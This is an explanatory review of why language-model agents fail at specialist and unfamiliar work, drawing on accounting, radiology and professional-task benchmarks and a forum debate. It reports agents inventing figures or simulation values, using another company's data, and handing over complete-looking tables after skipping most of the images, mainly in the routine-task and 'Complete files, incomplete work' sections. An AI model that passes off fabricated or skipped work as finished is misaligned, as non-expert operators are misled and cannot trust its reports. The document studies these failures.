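# Why language-model agents fail on unfamiliar tasks: missing knowledge or failed generalisation

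## What counts as missing knowledge and what counts as failed generalisation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language-model agent (here, "agent") is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, sees the result and chooses again, until it gives a final answer or reaches a set limit. Agents have become good at programming, where developers train them heavily. They often fail at specialist work and in unusual settings, and there is no settled explanation for this. An agent may lack a fact or procedure, it may fail to apply what it knows to the new case, or it may poorly predict how its environment will respond to its actions.

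Passing an accounting exam is evidently different from closing a company's books. GPT-4 was already averaging 85.1% across four professional accounting exams in 2023. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks built around ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its attempts. The designers kept material on which three earlier models had scored badly, so ordinary bookkeeping is probably easier than these tasks.

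The harness is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and runs the loop. The plain harness used for the main APEX-Accounting results gives the model 91 tools for files, spreadsheets, mail, code and accounting software, returns the result of each call, and treats the first message without a tool call as the final answer. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run. The operator is the person who sets the task and receives the result.

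In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score on a budget-approval task from 75.0% to 98.3% by giving it a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a script that blocked repeated messages. On APEX-Accounting, however, a purpose-built harness changed the average score by only 1.2 percentage points, so the harness is probably not the main reason strong models fail at that kind of work.

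### Why "outside the training domain" is hard to define

A model's training distribution is the range of texts, tasks and environments in its training, with their relative frequency. For older machine-learning systems, "out of distribution" had a fairly precise meaning. With x as the input and y as the correct output, the distribution shifts if p(x) changes, so that different inputs appear, or if p(y | x) changes, so that the same input calls for a different output. For an accounting system trained on English invoices, invoices in Icelandic would be a shift in p(x). A country whose rules require a different entry for an ordinary invoice would be a shift in p(y | x). The second shift is more troublesome because nothing on the invoice looks unusual.

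*LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, gives this two-part definition but warns that it fits such models poorly, because their training data are inaccessible or too large to explore and their tasks have no clear boundaries. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likewise notes that it is hard to establish what such a large corpus leaves out. Using newer data does not remove this difficulty. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used product reviews and medical cases collected after 2021 as unfamiliar material, but conceded that they might not be unfamiliar, since both domains are common on the internet.

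Outsiders cannot set up a clean case with a commercial model, so researchers who want one have to build it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a model trained from scratch on stories that contain essentially no spelling mistakes, then introduces typos.

Tasks can also be more or less unfamiliar. A model may have read thousands of pages about bookkeeping but never practised closing a set of books. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, reports that language models cope with mild shifts in distribution, but that their performance can drop abruptly on severe ones, such as highly specialised jargon. There is dispute over whether the label "outside the distribution" explains such a drop or only renames it.

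### One wrong entry, four possible causes

Suppose an agent is closing the December books of a subsidiary in an invented country. Under an equally invented rule there, if repairs to a rented building cost more than 2% of the annual rent, counting all invoices for the same job together, the company must spread the cost evenly over the months left on the lease. The rent is 600,000 a year, so the threshold is 12,000. A roofer has sent three invoices of 10,000 each for one repair, and 30 months of the lease remain, including December. The correct December charge is 30,000 / 30 = 1,000. The agent books all 30,000 in December, so the operator receives accounts that overstate the month's costs by 29,000.

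The rule may have been absent from the training data, the prompt and the files. This is missing knowledge. An agent cannot work out an arbitrary 2% threshold by thinking more. At most, a careful agent could notice that it does not know the local treatment of repairs, and report that.

Alternatively, the model may have unretrieved knowledge, meaning that it can recite the rule when asked but does not recall it while posting invoices. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tries to measure how often models store facts that they cannot reach, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model passes a prompt if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original passage up to the missing name. It *knows* the fact only if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two of which ask for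 the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, which count a fact as encoded after one success but rule out knowing it after one failure. Wikipedia is also among the texts a model is most likely to have stored, so the high encoding figure is weak evidence that a model has stored a small country's repair rule. These failures also occur on direct questions, whereas the accounting agent would have answered a direct question correctly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the agent's in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted individual facts from the reasoning of models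 trained to reason at length, and added them to the prompts of the base models those were built from. Scores could rise even when the base model already knew the facts, because it had not recalled the relevant fact when it needed it.

The third possibility is that the rule is in the group's accounting manual, in a folder that the agent listed but never opened. This is ungathered information, and it occurs in one of the APEX-Accounting traces. The agent had to check how a law firm had classified costs advanced for its clients. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it retrieved the relevant bills and ledger records but did not open the addendum with the controlling authorisation, and missed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees booked to the wrong account. *ACCORD* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. Acting before acquiring the necessary information accounted for 8 of 30 failures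 of a GPT-5-mini agent in a simulated household and 11 of 30 in a set of simulated apps. In some of these cases, the agent had found the right document but assumed what was in it.

Finally, the agent may open the manual and quote the rule in its trace, including the instruction to count the invoices together, but still compare each invoice of 10,000 with the threshold of 12,000 and expense all three. This is failed generalisation because the agent had the needed facts in view and did not apply them correctly to a new case.

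*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests roughly this condition with 1,899 tasks whose new material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, is all in the prompt. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded, solved 23.7%. Without the material, the solving rate was below 1%. Misunderstanding doesn't account for all of the failures, because a solution must meet every criterion for its task (16.6 on average), and at least a third of the failures involved formatting errors. But for every model, 60% or more of the failed solutions misused the supplied material. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in seven models, most of them from 2024. They defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but got about 40% of the questions wrong when they had to produce or edit an example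 of a concept they had correctly defined.

Failed generalisation also includes cases where an agent read the manual forty steps ago and no longer uses it, because the rule was in view, though "forgetting" would describe these cases better. A failure can also have more than one cause. In the law-firm trace, the agent passed over the addendum and then took the zero balance on the client-costs account as evidence that nothing needed correcting, even though the error would have produced a zero balance.

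### World models

The repair rule determines which entry is correct, but the agent also needs a world model to predict what the accounting software will do when it posts an entry. A world model is a representation that predicts what state follows from a given state and action, written P(s' | s, a). Here s is the current state of the books, a is an action such as posting an entry, and s' is the state of the books afterwards. If December is already locked, a good world model assigns high probability to a state in which the software has rejected the entry and the ledger is unchanged. An agent with a perfect world model could predict that the ledger will show 30,000 in repairs and still not know that the figure is wrong.

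Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates such a predictor from a policy, which selects the next action given the task and the history of observations and actions. In practice an agent rarely sees the whole state, only a few screens or files, so the useful thing to predict is the next observation, given that history and the action it is considering. Zhu also complains, fairly, that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, since people apply it to video generators, simulators, and models that predict actions and observations together.

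An implicit world model is predictive knowledge held in the language model's weights or activations. Ordinary text describes many actions and their consequences, so a model may acquire some of this knowledge by learning to predict text. An explicit world model is a separate predictor, program or written set of rules that the agent can consult, test and revise. It could be a sandbox copy of the ledger, or a file of notes on how the software treats locked periods, if the agent corrected the notes whenever a prediction failed.

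A model may not act on information it contains. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed agents moving through grid worlds described in text. They found that the agents often represented the state of the grid and the value of their options more reliably than their behaviour reflected. They add that their measurements do not identify the cause of any single failure.

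### Why the diagnosis matters

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, use the term "knowledge-state aliasing" for cases where the same visible weakness can come from different states of knowledge. They examined cases where a small model of four billion parameters failed to apply something. In 29.1% of these cases, the model could neither recognise nor recall the associated facts they tested, while in 13.3% it could recall all of them. They also prove that if two such states have no best remedy in common, a method that chooses the remedy from the visible weakness alone cannot choose the best remedy for both.

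The practical effect was large in their retraining experiments on a company's safety and compliance documents. Training only for access to the facts gave a final score of 23.17, and training only for their use gave 48.00. Choosing between the two by the visible weakness gave 53.75, and adding a fresh estimate of the model's state before each round gave 58.92. An estimate made once and never updated gave 39.00, which is worse than making none. The experiments retrained one small model and involved no agent, so the numbers will not transfer, but the logic of choosing training by the model's current weakness should.

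For the repair rule, the remedies would look something like this:

| Condition | Likely to help | Likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The rule itself, in the prompt, the files or later training | More time to reason |
| Unretrieved knowledge | A prompt to list the local rules that bear on an entry before posting it | Retraining on texts that the model has already absorbed |
| Ungathered information | Better search, or a harness that requires the agent to read the manual first | More documents in the same folder |
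| Failed generalisation | Training on applying new rules, worked examples, or a programmed check on the total per job | Another copy of the rule |

A company that misdiagnoses why its agent fails can spend a lot of money on the wrong fix. In 74 low-scoring APEX-Accounting runs by the three best models, 59–79% of each model's failures were attributed to reasoning. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and a language model did the final sorting. In one run, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted $15,000. A larger document library would not have prevented that error. The supplied-information test checks the cause directly by rerunning the task with the suspected missing information provided. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) applies a version of this test to agents that overlook their users' stated preferences.

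### Whose expertise is missing

The operator's lack of expertise is easy to confuse with the model's. An owner who has just bought the foreign subsidiary might omit the repair rule from a request because they have never heard of it, even though the task is routine for a model trained on many textbooks that cover the rule. A local bookkeeper with twenty years' practice might type the same one-line request because the rule seems too obvious to mention, but if the country is small enough, the rule may be missing from the model's training data.

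Such requests are normal. The APEX-Accounting prompts are designed to omit methods that a competent accountant would already know, and Yang and colleagues observe that real instructions often leave out details which the agent must fill in from training or its surroundings. The operator's expertise matters again when they review the agent's work, because the bookkeeper would immediately question a 30,000 repair charge that the new owner would approve.

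In the cases in between, it also matters whether the agent can ask. If only the bookkeeper knows a fact, it counts as missing knowledge when the agent cannot reach her. If she would have answered a message, it is information the agent did not gather. Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that need a human in the loop, so their scores do not measure whether an agent asks when it should instead of assuming.

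## The errors that recur on unfamiliar and specialist work

Agents make many of the same mistakes on routine work as on unfamiliar work, so it helps to start with routine work. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) analyses 900 traces of agents doing ordinary office computing tasks, such as creating folders, copying lines out of long text files, calculating averages from data files and querying databases. Three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each attempted ten tasks 30 times. An agent could make one tool call per round and had 20 rounds to finish. Roig ran these 2025 models with extended reasoning switched off, so current agents probably fail less often on the same tasks. The kinds of failure therefore matter more than the counts.

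### Four patterns in routine tasks

Agents often acted before inspecting anything. In one task, Granite had to find a figure in a database it had not seen, and began by querying a table it guessed was called "orders". The table was actually called "enterprise_orders", so the software returned an error. In 13 of 30 runs, the agent then looked up the real names and got the answer right. Wrong guesses about the values inside a table are harder to recover from because they cause no error message. When an agent filtered for the region "SW" without checking how the database recorded regions, the query returned zero, and the agent reported that as the answer.

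Agents also replaced missing information with plausible substitutes. DeepSeek and Maverick would search for the requested company, find that it was not in the database, and then use the figures of a company with a similar name. The expected answer was zero. That standard is slightly harsh, since the instructions had no rule for missing companies and a human analyst might well have asked whether the name was misspelled. But using another company's figures is worse than answering zero or asking.

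Irrelevant material misled all three models. In one task, the agent had to total the revenue from a region's sales. The orders table already held the value of each order, but the models sometimes multiplied it by the item's base price, taken from a products table they did not need. An order worth 500 for an item with a base price of 20 would then count as 10,000. DeepSeek failed ten of its 30 runs, all because of this mistake. Yet it succeeded in all 30 runs of another task with three irrelevant data files, so irrelevant material probably does the most harm when it looks relevant to the calculation.

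Roig's remaining pattern is breakdown under load, in which an agent produces malformed tool calls or endless repetitive text, typically after copying a large file into a program or after several failed repairs. Maverick produced such repetitive text in 14 of its 28 failures on a task with four data files and six questions. "Load" is a loose description, because Roig found no clear trigger for those 14 cases, and Granite once failed 19 times to repair a simple request to create a folder because it kept leaving out a closing brace. In another run, Maverick couldn't get its program to work and submitted made-up "hypothetical" figures of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5.

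Roig concludes that success depended more on recovering from mistakes than on avoiding them. In 21 of Maverick's 22 successes on a simpler data task, the model guessed a wrong column name, got an impossible result such as an average age of 0.0, and then corrected its program. Training seems to improve recovery. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full set of 19 tasks, against 59.4% for the earlier V3, which has the same architecture. Roig credits reinforcement learning after the initial training, but concedes that nobody outside a developer can firmly attribute such behaviour to a particular training method.

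### Confusions within a specialist subject

The office tasks required little specialist knowledge. In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) examined over 1.5 million lines of logs from agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents worked on general research questions, some of which required specialist knowledge.

In one graph theory task, the agent confused Eulerian circuits with Hamiltonian circuits and gave a valid solution to the wrong problem. An Eulerian circuit is a closed route through a network that uses every link exactly once, while a Hamiltonian circuit is a closed route that visits every point exactly once. A network can have one without the other. For example, two triangles that share one corner have an Eulerian circuit, because a pen can trace all six sides in one closed route without repeating any. They have no Hamiltonian circuit, because any closed route through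 all five corners must pass through the shared corner twice.

Another agent took a p-value of 0.04 to mean a 4% chance that the result was wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. The chance that a positive result is wrong also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and its test gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and 4% of those that don't. The laboratory will get 80 correct positive results and 36 false ones, so 31% of its positive results will be wrong.

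Some other errors came from confusing related people or terms within a field. One agent credited a poem by Dai Wangshu to Hu Shi, another Chinese writer. An agent looking for baseball statistics searched only for "walks" and missed the data listed under "base on balls". More worryingly, one agent used impressive quantum physics jargon to define a "mean tangle", a term that did not exist in that context.

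Circuits and p-values are textbook material, and the models could very likely have defined them correctly if asked. If so, they had the relevant knowledge but failed to retrieve it. But Pei and colleagues did not ask them directly, and a model may instead have learned the p-value error from the writing of human researchers, who often make the same mistake. *SCOPE* describes such errors as recurrent but does not count them, so it is unclear how common they are.

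### Agents' Last Exam

Professional tasks allow a more systematic comparison. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 experts, who submitted projects they had completed in their own work, often over days or weeks. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, from radiology to manufacturing, although 323 of the instances still awaited final checks. The agent works on a virtual machine with the professional software for the task, and has five hours to save its files in an output folder.

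A program then scores the files from 0 to 1 against a reference that the agent cannot see. Ordinary code does all the scoring for 93.2% of the published workflows. For the rest, which mostly involve images or video, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result. Most tasks have a condition that the work must meet before it earns any marks. In a machining task, for example, the agent writes instructions for a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, the program simulates the finished part and calculates

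score = 0.70 × f(0.3 mm) + 0.30 × f(2.0 mm),

where f(d) is the share of the part's surface that lies within distance d of the reference. A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 90% within 2.0 mm would score 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69. The agent passes a task only if it gets full credit.

GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, was the strongest combination in the main results. It solves 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a well-known test in which agents work by typing commands, but it passed only 24.0% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. On the easiest of the exam's three tiers, it passed 38.1% of tasks and averaged 64.7 out of 100. On the middle tier, which covers all 55 fields, it passed 22.7% and averaged 36.0. On the hardest tier, it passed none of the 38 tasks and averaged 11.2.

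The hardest tier consists of workflows that most agents never pass in full, so its definition partly explains the 0% pass rate. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.5. The 58-point gap between the two tests is harder to dismiss. The same agent passed 23.3% of the 105 tasks that agents can attempt from the command line alone, so unfamiliar graphical software does not explain the gap. Agents also rarely ran out of time, with only 3.8% of runs reaching the five-hour limit. The harness mattered less than the model. Scores for GPT-5.5 varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, while scores for twelve models in one harness varied by 16.8 points.

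Length is a more serious rival explanation, because the professional tasks require much longer sessions than those in Terminal-Bench. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that web agents which completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history, even though the necessary information was still available to the models. The gap between 82% and 24.0% therefore reflects some mixture of unfamiliar subjects and longer work, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

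Performance also varied by field. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, with average scores of roughly 55–85%, and worst in education, at under 25%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models far more on using tools in fields close to coding. That explanation doesn't fit agriculture well, unless its tasks are mostly data analysis.

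### Complete files, incomplete work

In one radiology task, the agent received nine chest X-rays. On each, two readers had drawn boxes around a suspected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The agent had to look at each image, decide which reader's box was better and record its decisions in three tables. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed all three tables in the right format for all nine patients. But it had examined only a few of the images in detail. It judged the later ones using box coordinates and rules of thumb, and it scored 0.333.

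The coordinates show where the readers disagree, but deciding which of them is right requires looking at the image. This is ungathered information, since the images were in the input folder. A closer look might have raised the score if the model can recognise atelectasis, but the run does not establish whether it can.

Sun and colleagues describe four other runs by the same agent:

| Task | What the agent delivered | What was wrong | Score |
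|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate plastic filling a mould with four cavities | A results file with pressures, forces and times | Some values were the agent's estimates and did not come from the simulation | 0.476 |
| Match a character's movements to a video | An animated character and a preview | The preview lasted about 4 seconds instead of 13.6, and the movements were too small | 0.429 |
| Cut a bird out of green-screen footage and place it over a sky | A video of a bird against a sky | The bird and background did not match the reference image | 0 |
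| Turn an orchestral recording into a printed score | A digital music file | The printed score and the screenshot were apparently missing | 0 |

These five runs are only illustrations, so they do not show how often each error occurs. In four of them, the agent produced something that resembled the requested work but skipped or botched the part that required a specialist's skill.

### Which errors are peculiar to unfamiliar work

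Command-line work is a good baseline because developers train agents on it heavily. The best systems now complete 87.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models of about nine billion parameters with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, on that test and an easier one. On the easier test, the most common failures for all three models included repeating steps, disobeying the specification and failing to verify the work properly. The small models made each of these errors more often, but they did not fail in fundamentally different ways.

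GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, and another language model, GPT-5, assigned the failure labels. Roig had tried using language models to analyse traces and gave up because their findings sounded plausible but often proved unsound on close reading. Still, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *TRACE*, using about 10,000 traces of seven models on four other tests, including customer service and simulated household tasks. They find that certain failure patterns recur across tests and model families.

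So when an agent repeats itself, ignores an instruction or fails to check its work, that does not show a particular weakness with unfamiliar tasks. Roig's four patterns don't show one either, because they occurred in work with files and database queries, which are very common in a model's training data.

A better candidate is confusion between neighbouring concepts, such as the two kinds of circuit, but agents make similar mistakes on everyday tasks. When Roig's agents had to count the orders above an amount such as 24,734, some compared the threshold with the order's identification number instead of its value. Another candidate is replacing the specialist's method with a more familiar one. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, yet agents mostly avoided it and wrote scripts instead. But Granite did something similar with a simple data file.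 In all 30 runs of one task, it read through the file and guessed the average instead of writing a short program to calculate it.

The remaining errors occur because the model has never encountered a particular fact or rule, such as the invented country's 2% rule for repairs. Almost by definition, these errors occur only on unfamiliar work. Most of the others seem to be the same in kind on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but how easily the agent can notice them probably differs.

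Maverick could correct its guess about a column name because an average customer age of zero is obviously wrong. An agent that makes up the clamping force for a plastic mould can't spot its error this way unless it knows what forces are realistic. The software may not reveal the mistake either, since a solution to the wrong kind of circuit problem runs without the error message that a query to a missing table would produce. Roig argues that recovery from errors separates good agents from bad ones, but specialist work lacks many of the signals that recovery depends on.

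This account fits the cases, but none of these studies tests it directly by applying the same failure labels to familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal length. Such a comparison could show that unfamiliar work also makes the initial errors more frequent, which seems likely for conceptual confusions.

### When the operator is not an expert

An expert who reviews an agent's work can supply some of the missing signals, but an operator from outside the field usually cannot, and is also likely to give the agent a poorer brief.

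Agents tend to handle incomplete instructions badly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe NoisyToolBench, a test that gives models ambiguous user instructions, in which models often invented a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking for it. One proposed explanation is that models learn to predict the next piece of text, so they continue where a person would stop and ask. This is plausible, but it does not explain why further training has not removed the behaviour.

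Roig's data show roughly how much a better brief can help. Granite's success on the database task rose from 13 of 30 runs to 30 of 30 in a version that told it to look up the database's structure first. On a harder version with six questions, a hint to examine the structure first and to answer zero for any missing company raised DeepSeek's average from 52.9% to 87.5%. Anyone who had worked with that database would know to include such advice.

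Most of DeepSeek's remaining failures involved order statuses that were missing from the data, which the hint had not mentioned. The agent had a rule for missing companies but did not extend it to this very similar case. If that is typical, the operator has to foresee each gap separately, which someone new to the field has little chance of doing. In the radiology task, a radiologist might have asked for a written finding on every image, which would also have made it easier to notice that the agent had skipped most of them.

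The scores in Agents' Last Exam do not reflect how easy an error is to spot. The orchestral transcription scored zero, but any operator would notice that the printed score was missing. The mould simulation scored 0.476, yet its made-up pressures sit in the right fields next to real ones, and only an engineer is likely to question them. Similarly, a hospital administrator could confirm that each X-ray table has nine rows and that every column is complete, and would have no reason to reject the tables.

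Pei and colleagues warn that invented jargon can mislead users who are not experts, but they base this on reading logs, not on testing users. There is better evidence that the quality of review matters, at least when the reviewers are models. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, at each task in the easier of their two terminal tests. They then had different models pick the attempt most likely to be correct. Choosing at random gave a correct solution 42.0% of the time. The small model's own choices were correct 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%, while a perfect reviewer would have reached 85.0%. On one task from the harder test, only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, but the small model rated 31 as successes.

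Human reviewers will differ from these models, and a person who can run the result has an advantage over a model that only reads the trace. But the experiment shows how much the value of the same agent's output can vary with the reviewer's skill.

Asking the agent how confident it is would not solve the problem. Before starting another of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never did. All three models in the study were overconfident on average. On the easier test, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance of success by an average of 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

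Experts can find a project seriously lacking even when much of the work is sound. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on either research question.

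Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But these authors had just worked through the same questions, so few people were better placed to judge whether the agents had answered them. An operator with no research experience would have seen working code and finished experiments, and could easily have believed the project had succeeded.

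## Four explanations and the case for each

Jeremy Howard helped pioneer the now-standard method of training a language model on general text and then adapting it to particular tasks. Models type about 90% of his new code. In a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he said he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid" several times a day. He takes this to mean that the conversation has left the training distribution.

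The interview started a long argument on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. Some participants agreed with Howard that models generalise badly. Others thought the models lacked context, or that people and models differ only in how far they can go beyond their experience. Another explanation, from researchers such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, is that language models have no adequate world model.

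### Missing knowledge or context

One participant in the thread, a longtime programmer, thinks models fail mostly because they don't know enough about the situation or what the user needs. The programmer thinks Claude would be smarter than them in every way if it knew everything relevant that they know, but it never does. The more they tell it about a research problem, including which approaches failed and why, the closer its work comes to their own level.

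This would explain why a model can do well under close supervision and badly as an agent. An agent has to find its own context, but a model with little context is unreliable, so it searches badly, and all its later work depends on what it found. In the accounting example, an agent that doesn't suspect a special rule for repairs has no reason to open the manual that contains it. The programmer gets round this by writing long instructions that anticipate likely confusions and by running the model through a fixed sequence of stages. The programmer gave up coding agents after getting tired of maintaining the code.

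More speculatively, the programmer suggests that some stupid answers are competent answers to a different request. A model serves many kinds of user, and some would be happy with a catchy answer that an expert would see through. Unless the prompt shows that an expert is asking, it doesn't indicate which kind of answer is wanted. A fairly easy test would be to phrase the same facts in a novice's words and in an expert's, then compare the answers.

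Another participant asked how much of Claude's success was due to the programmer, since finding the right context is a large part of solving any problem. The programmer had already conceded much of this by saying that the excitement about agents would be justified if they could do that laborious preparation themselves. But if an agent could have found the context itself, its failure should be attributed to not gathering information rather than to missing knowledge.

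Supplying the information doesn't always help either. In CL-bench, models often misused the material they were given. A defender of the context explanation could reply that the model also needed advice on how to apply the rules. That is reasonable up to a point, but an operator could give the accounting agent the repair rule, then a reminder to combine the invoices, then the combined total, and finally the correct entry. The agent would eventually succeed, but by then the operator would have done the work. "Insufficient context" can explain any failure unless someone decides beforehand what information the agent should need.

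### Agents that cannot retain what they learn

A variant of this explanation is that agents fail because they don't retain what they learn. An accountant who learns the repair rule in January will normally still know it in December. But a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so an agent keeps the rule only while it is in the context (the text the model can take in at once) or in notes the agent can reread. When Claude played the video game Pokémon in a public experiment, it got stuck in loops and had to relearn things dozens of times.

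People usually move beyond their experience in small steps over months, each step building on the last. One participant in the LessWrong thread therefore expects that a system will do badly on new problems if it can't keep learning. The participant thinks this limitation, along with the fact that models could only manage short tasks at the time, explains most of what Howard observed.

Notes, searchable records and very long contexts can serve many of the purposes of memory, but they can also preserve mistakes. One programmer turned off a chatbot's memory after the chatbot completely misunderstood his code, because he feared that the misunderstanding would affect every later conversation.

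An agent can also have a record of its failures and not learn from it. In one example from Kaj Sotala's 2025 essay *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a player repeatedly beat o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, at tic-tac-toe by using the same strategy within a single conversation. The model tried moves apparently at random, including mirror images of moves that had already failed, and finally conceded a game it could have won on its next move. A better memory alone would not have fixed this, because the earlier games were all in the conversation. Current models are much stronger than o1.

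### Failed generalisation

Howard explains the problem by comparing a language model to a curve fitted to data. Suppose a plant is 0 cm tall at the start, 8 cm after one week and 12 cm after two, and its height will level off at 16 cm. The curve y = 10x − 2x², with x in weeks, passes through all three measurements. After a week and a half, it predicts 10.5 cm, which is close to the true 10.3. After six weeks, it predicts −12 cm, when the plant is almost 16 cm tall. Predicting between the measurements is interpolation and predicting beyond them is extrapolation. Howard thinks language models do the same in many more dimensions, and that they can interpolate in so many ways that nobody yet knows the limits.

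Howard's main example is a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. Anthropic had Claude write one in the language Rust, without access to the source code of existing compilers. But Claude's training data contained LLVM, a widely used foundation for compilers, and many programs built on it. Howard therefore sees the result as a translation of existing work into Rust. He adds that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, recognised in Claude's code one of his own design choices, which Lattner now considers a mistake and which no other compiler had copied.

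The copied mistake is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM, though it doesn't show how much of the compiler came from there. The interviewer, Tim Scarfe, pointed out that Claude could also run a large set of tests whenever it changed the code, so some of its success may have come from correcting its own errors. Howard replied that Claude hardly needed to, because existing software already passes those tests. Having Claude write a compiler for a newly invented language, with equally good tests, would help show whether it can succeed without an existing compiler to draw on.

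Sotala argues from much simpler tasks. He doubts that a model's architecture can handle real novelty if enormous amounts of training don't enable the model to do things that many schoolchildren could do. In one case, he and Claude were writing a story about federal agents who suspect that hostile spirits have infested a hospital. Claude suggested that the agents pose as health inspectors to enter restricted areas, although they had the legal authority to enter as themselves. When Sotala pointed this out, Claude immediately agreed.

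He finds this similar to an idea of Thane Ruthenis, whose essay *A Bear Case* predicts that known methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at everything. According to Ruthenis, a language model finds the stored problem most like the one in front of it, fills in some details and solves that instead. People can build a new model of the actual problem and adjust it until it fits. Ruthenis compares the difference to filling in an irregular shape with a pencil versus covering it with the closest matches from a box of paper cut-outs. A bigger box gives a better fit, but awkward shapes need ever more pieces.

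Sotala's best-known example is a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board with six named pieces and three empty squares. He asked five models for the fewest moves to a target arrangement. In Claude's answer, a piece vanished and later reappeared. The other four models all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbade. GPT-4.5 also claimed that the minimum was 30 moves, but it is 15. Each piece needs at least one move for every row and column between its start and its target, and these distances (2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3) add up to 15. An online solver found a solution of that length.

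This example supports Sotala's conclusion less well than it first appears. When he instead began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude had the knowledge but had not retrieved it the first time. A reader later gave the original prompt to o3, a newer OpenAI model, which wrote a search program without any hint and solved the puzzle. OpenAI released o3 within days of the essay, so the company very probably hadn't trained it on this example.

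Sotala said in advance that he would not change his mind if future models succeeded at his tasks, since developers could easily train models on those tasks. He was initially about 70% confident that models trained to reason at length would not alter the overall picture, but he lowered this to 30% at most after discussing it with readers.

Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues make a similar case from video games. They say a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* (2026). They propose a test that would require a model to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without previous training on any of them and in about the time a person would need.

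"Almost certain failure" now looks too strong, at least for simple games. The best verified score on the invented games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness. Google DeepMind also says that SIMA 2, an agent built with its Gemini language model, can play some 3D games it was not trained on. Neither result comes close to the test Togelius proposes.

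Popular Science also compares people with agents that learn by trial and error and get rewards for exploring. Such an agent may need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of play, while most people work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. That is 30 presses per second, so people also need far fewer actions. These are not language-model agents, so the comparison provides little evidence about why language models fail.

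The human advantage in games could also come from knowledge. Togelius and his colleagues argue that good games are designed around human intuition and common sense. A person opening a new game already knows that keys open doors and that unsupported things fall. If an agent fails because it lacks this knowledge, some of the evidence from games supports the missing-knowledge explanation.

### Does "outside the distribution" predict anything?

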